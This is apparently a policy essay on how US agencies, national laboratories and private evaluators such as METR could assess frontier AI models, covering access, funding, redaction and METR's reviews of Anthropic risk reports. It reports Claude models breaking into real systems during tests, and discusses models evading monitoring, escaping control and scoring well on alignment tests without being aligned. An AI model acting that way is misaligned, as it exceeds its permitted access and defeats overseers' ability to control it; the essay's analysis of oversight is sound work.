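The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Its candidates are MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already work on AI and cybersecurity and have secure facilities. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers.

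The proposal would also have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so a water utility could qualify because it supplies water, even if it had never bought anything from OpenAI.

The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and staff. A more serious weakness is that the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and already work with the agencies whose benchmark they would check. A centre might hesitate to report that an important client had set the threshold badly. Sending its report to the congressional intelligence committees as well as the NSA would make such a finding harder to suppress.

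### The Energy Department's laboratories

Fewer organisations could test for nuclear risks, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law. An evaluator without clearance could not write realistic questions about weapon design or recognise a dangerously accurate answer. The Energy Department's laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which design and maintain American nuclear weapons, could do both. The department's nuclear security agency began assessing Anthropic's models in 2024 and later helped the company build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

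The laboratories also employ biologists, who could check whether a model's dangerous answers are correct, which CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 did not do. Biological expertise is more widespread than nuclear expertise, so universities and health agencies could also do some of this work.

The Energy Department already has a small part in the administration's plans. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump's June memorandum on national security AI directs the Energy Secretary, along with defence and intelligence officials, to help companies protect advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. It does not require them to examine every new model. The laboratories' supercomputers would be of limited use for testing closed models, which normally run on their developers' servers. The supercomputers would be most useful for testing open-weight models, which the August framework leaves out.

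### Who pays private evaluators and who lets them in

A private evaluator can charge the developer, as a financial auditor does, or get its funding from the government or donors. METR was unpaid for its latest pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It tested the model through an ordinary software connection and received some information from the company. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR had no fee to lose, but Anthropic still controlled its access to the model and could influence the wording of the summary.

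Access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR employees nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Dario Amodei had promised such "embedded" evaluators in September and compared them to government supervisors who work inside some banks.

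Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors because supervisors have legal authority, while METR has only the access that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also considers METR's staff too small. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

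Gyges is right about the legal authority, and only a law could fix that. Congress could give an evaluator a right of access that the developer cannot end after a bad result, and the right to publish and to say when a redaction affects its conclusions. The ties between staff are harder to avoid, because few people can do this work and many of them know one another. Rules against owning shares in a developer or moving straight into a job there would help, as would assigning evaluators at random if there were enough of them.

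Even an evaluator with no legal powers can help uncover problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' test runs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it found a fourth case in a set of records the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in tests that another outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

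Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others looked for weaknesses in its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody got sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator with inside access to several developers would be a much more attractive target.

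### METR's October review

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is a good example of what a private evaluator can achieve with limited access. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. Its previous report had called this risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document.

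For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". METR had more information for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic also answered written questions and let the reviewers interview staff. In October Anthropic could have redacted this earlier review or stopped its publication, but it did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

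Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk was low because the models probably could not do much serious harm in secret, were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody had noticed, and, if they did, monitoring and other protections would probably limit the damage. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

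Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples, left out of the public one, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a careful outsider would conclude from the public version.

A simple calculation shows why it matters which claim supports the conclusion. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough (probability *a*), that is misaligned (*m*) and that gets past the protections (*s*), with each probability assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The risk is then

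*a* × *m* × *s*.

Multiplying invented values of 2%, 5% and 20% gives a risk of 0.02%. An evaluator who trusts only the first value, *a*, can say only that the risk is at most 2%. If a later model raises *a* to 40%, the risk calculated from all three values is 0.4%, but this evaluator can say only that it is at most 40%. METR's conclusion is therefore reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less reassuring about later ones.

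METR reached a similar result in other reviews. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

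The November review drew on much more inside information, but Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. Greater access therefore improved METR's own judgement more than other people's ability to check it.

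In all three reviews, METR criticised the evidence but accepted the main conclusion. It gave specific reasons for agreeing, which in May included its own tests of the model, though a sceptic could say that a company will tolerate this kind of disagreement from a reviewer it has invited. METR's independence won't be fully tested until it thinks that a risk is high.

### Ways to divide the work

Congress could give one agency the whole job. A company would then know whom to call, which the August framework leaves unclear, and one office would be responsible for any missed deadline. The agency could also act quickly in an emergency because it would already have the test results.

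If a single agency ran the tests, nobody would be well placed to catch its mistakes, and political pressure on one director could change every result. The choice of agency would also decide which dangers get attention. If only the NSA had tested GPT-6.1 Astra, it might have passed the model, which OpenAI shelved for reasons other than hacking ability. CAISI covers more kinds of risk, but on its present budget its tests would be slow or superficial.

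Alternatively, one body could write the standard and others could run the tests. CAISI could write the public part of the standard, while the NSA or a research centre tested for hacking and the Energy Department's laboratories tested for nuclear risks. NIST already does something similar for encryption products. It writes the standard, accredited private laboratories test the products, and a programme it runs with Canada checks the results and issues certificates. Makers have at times waited more than a year for a certificate, so separating the jobs does not by itself prevent delay.

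Separate testers can report that a standard is not working, and a second tester can catch the first one's mistakes, especially if their methods differ. Suppose each tester misses a serious weakness 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 4% of the time. But if half of each tester's misses come from a gap in the standard they share, both miss it about 11% of the time. The standard should therefore leave testers free to use their own methods. Two testers also raise more false alarms than one, so the law would have to establish who decides when they disagree.

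In a third arrangement, private evaluators would do the testing under licence from a regulator, roughly as the FRONTIER Act proposes. They can pay higher salaries than the government, and their number can grow with demand. They can also work inside companies all year, which suits slow problems such as poor monitoring or a badly designed staff survey. A group that works with several developers can also compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of how AI agents might escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

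Licensed evaluators would be more likely than government testers to miss dangers that only people with clearances understand. If developers choose and pay them, they may also become lenient. A regulator could repeat some of their tests at random, but with so few frontier models this would be a weak check. If it repeated one test in ten, an evaluator that wrongly passed five models would have only a 41% chance of being caught:

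1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

The regulator would do better to repeat the most important tests for every model.

A licence also requires agreement on what counts as a competent evaluation. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is ahead of what the science can support. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. A regulator can at least check whether a hacking attack works, but for loss of control it would need its own skilled staff to judge the quality of an evaluator's reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's.
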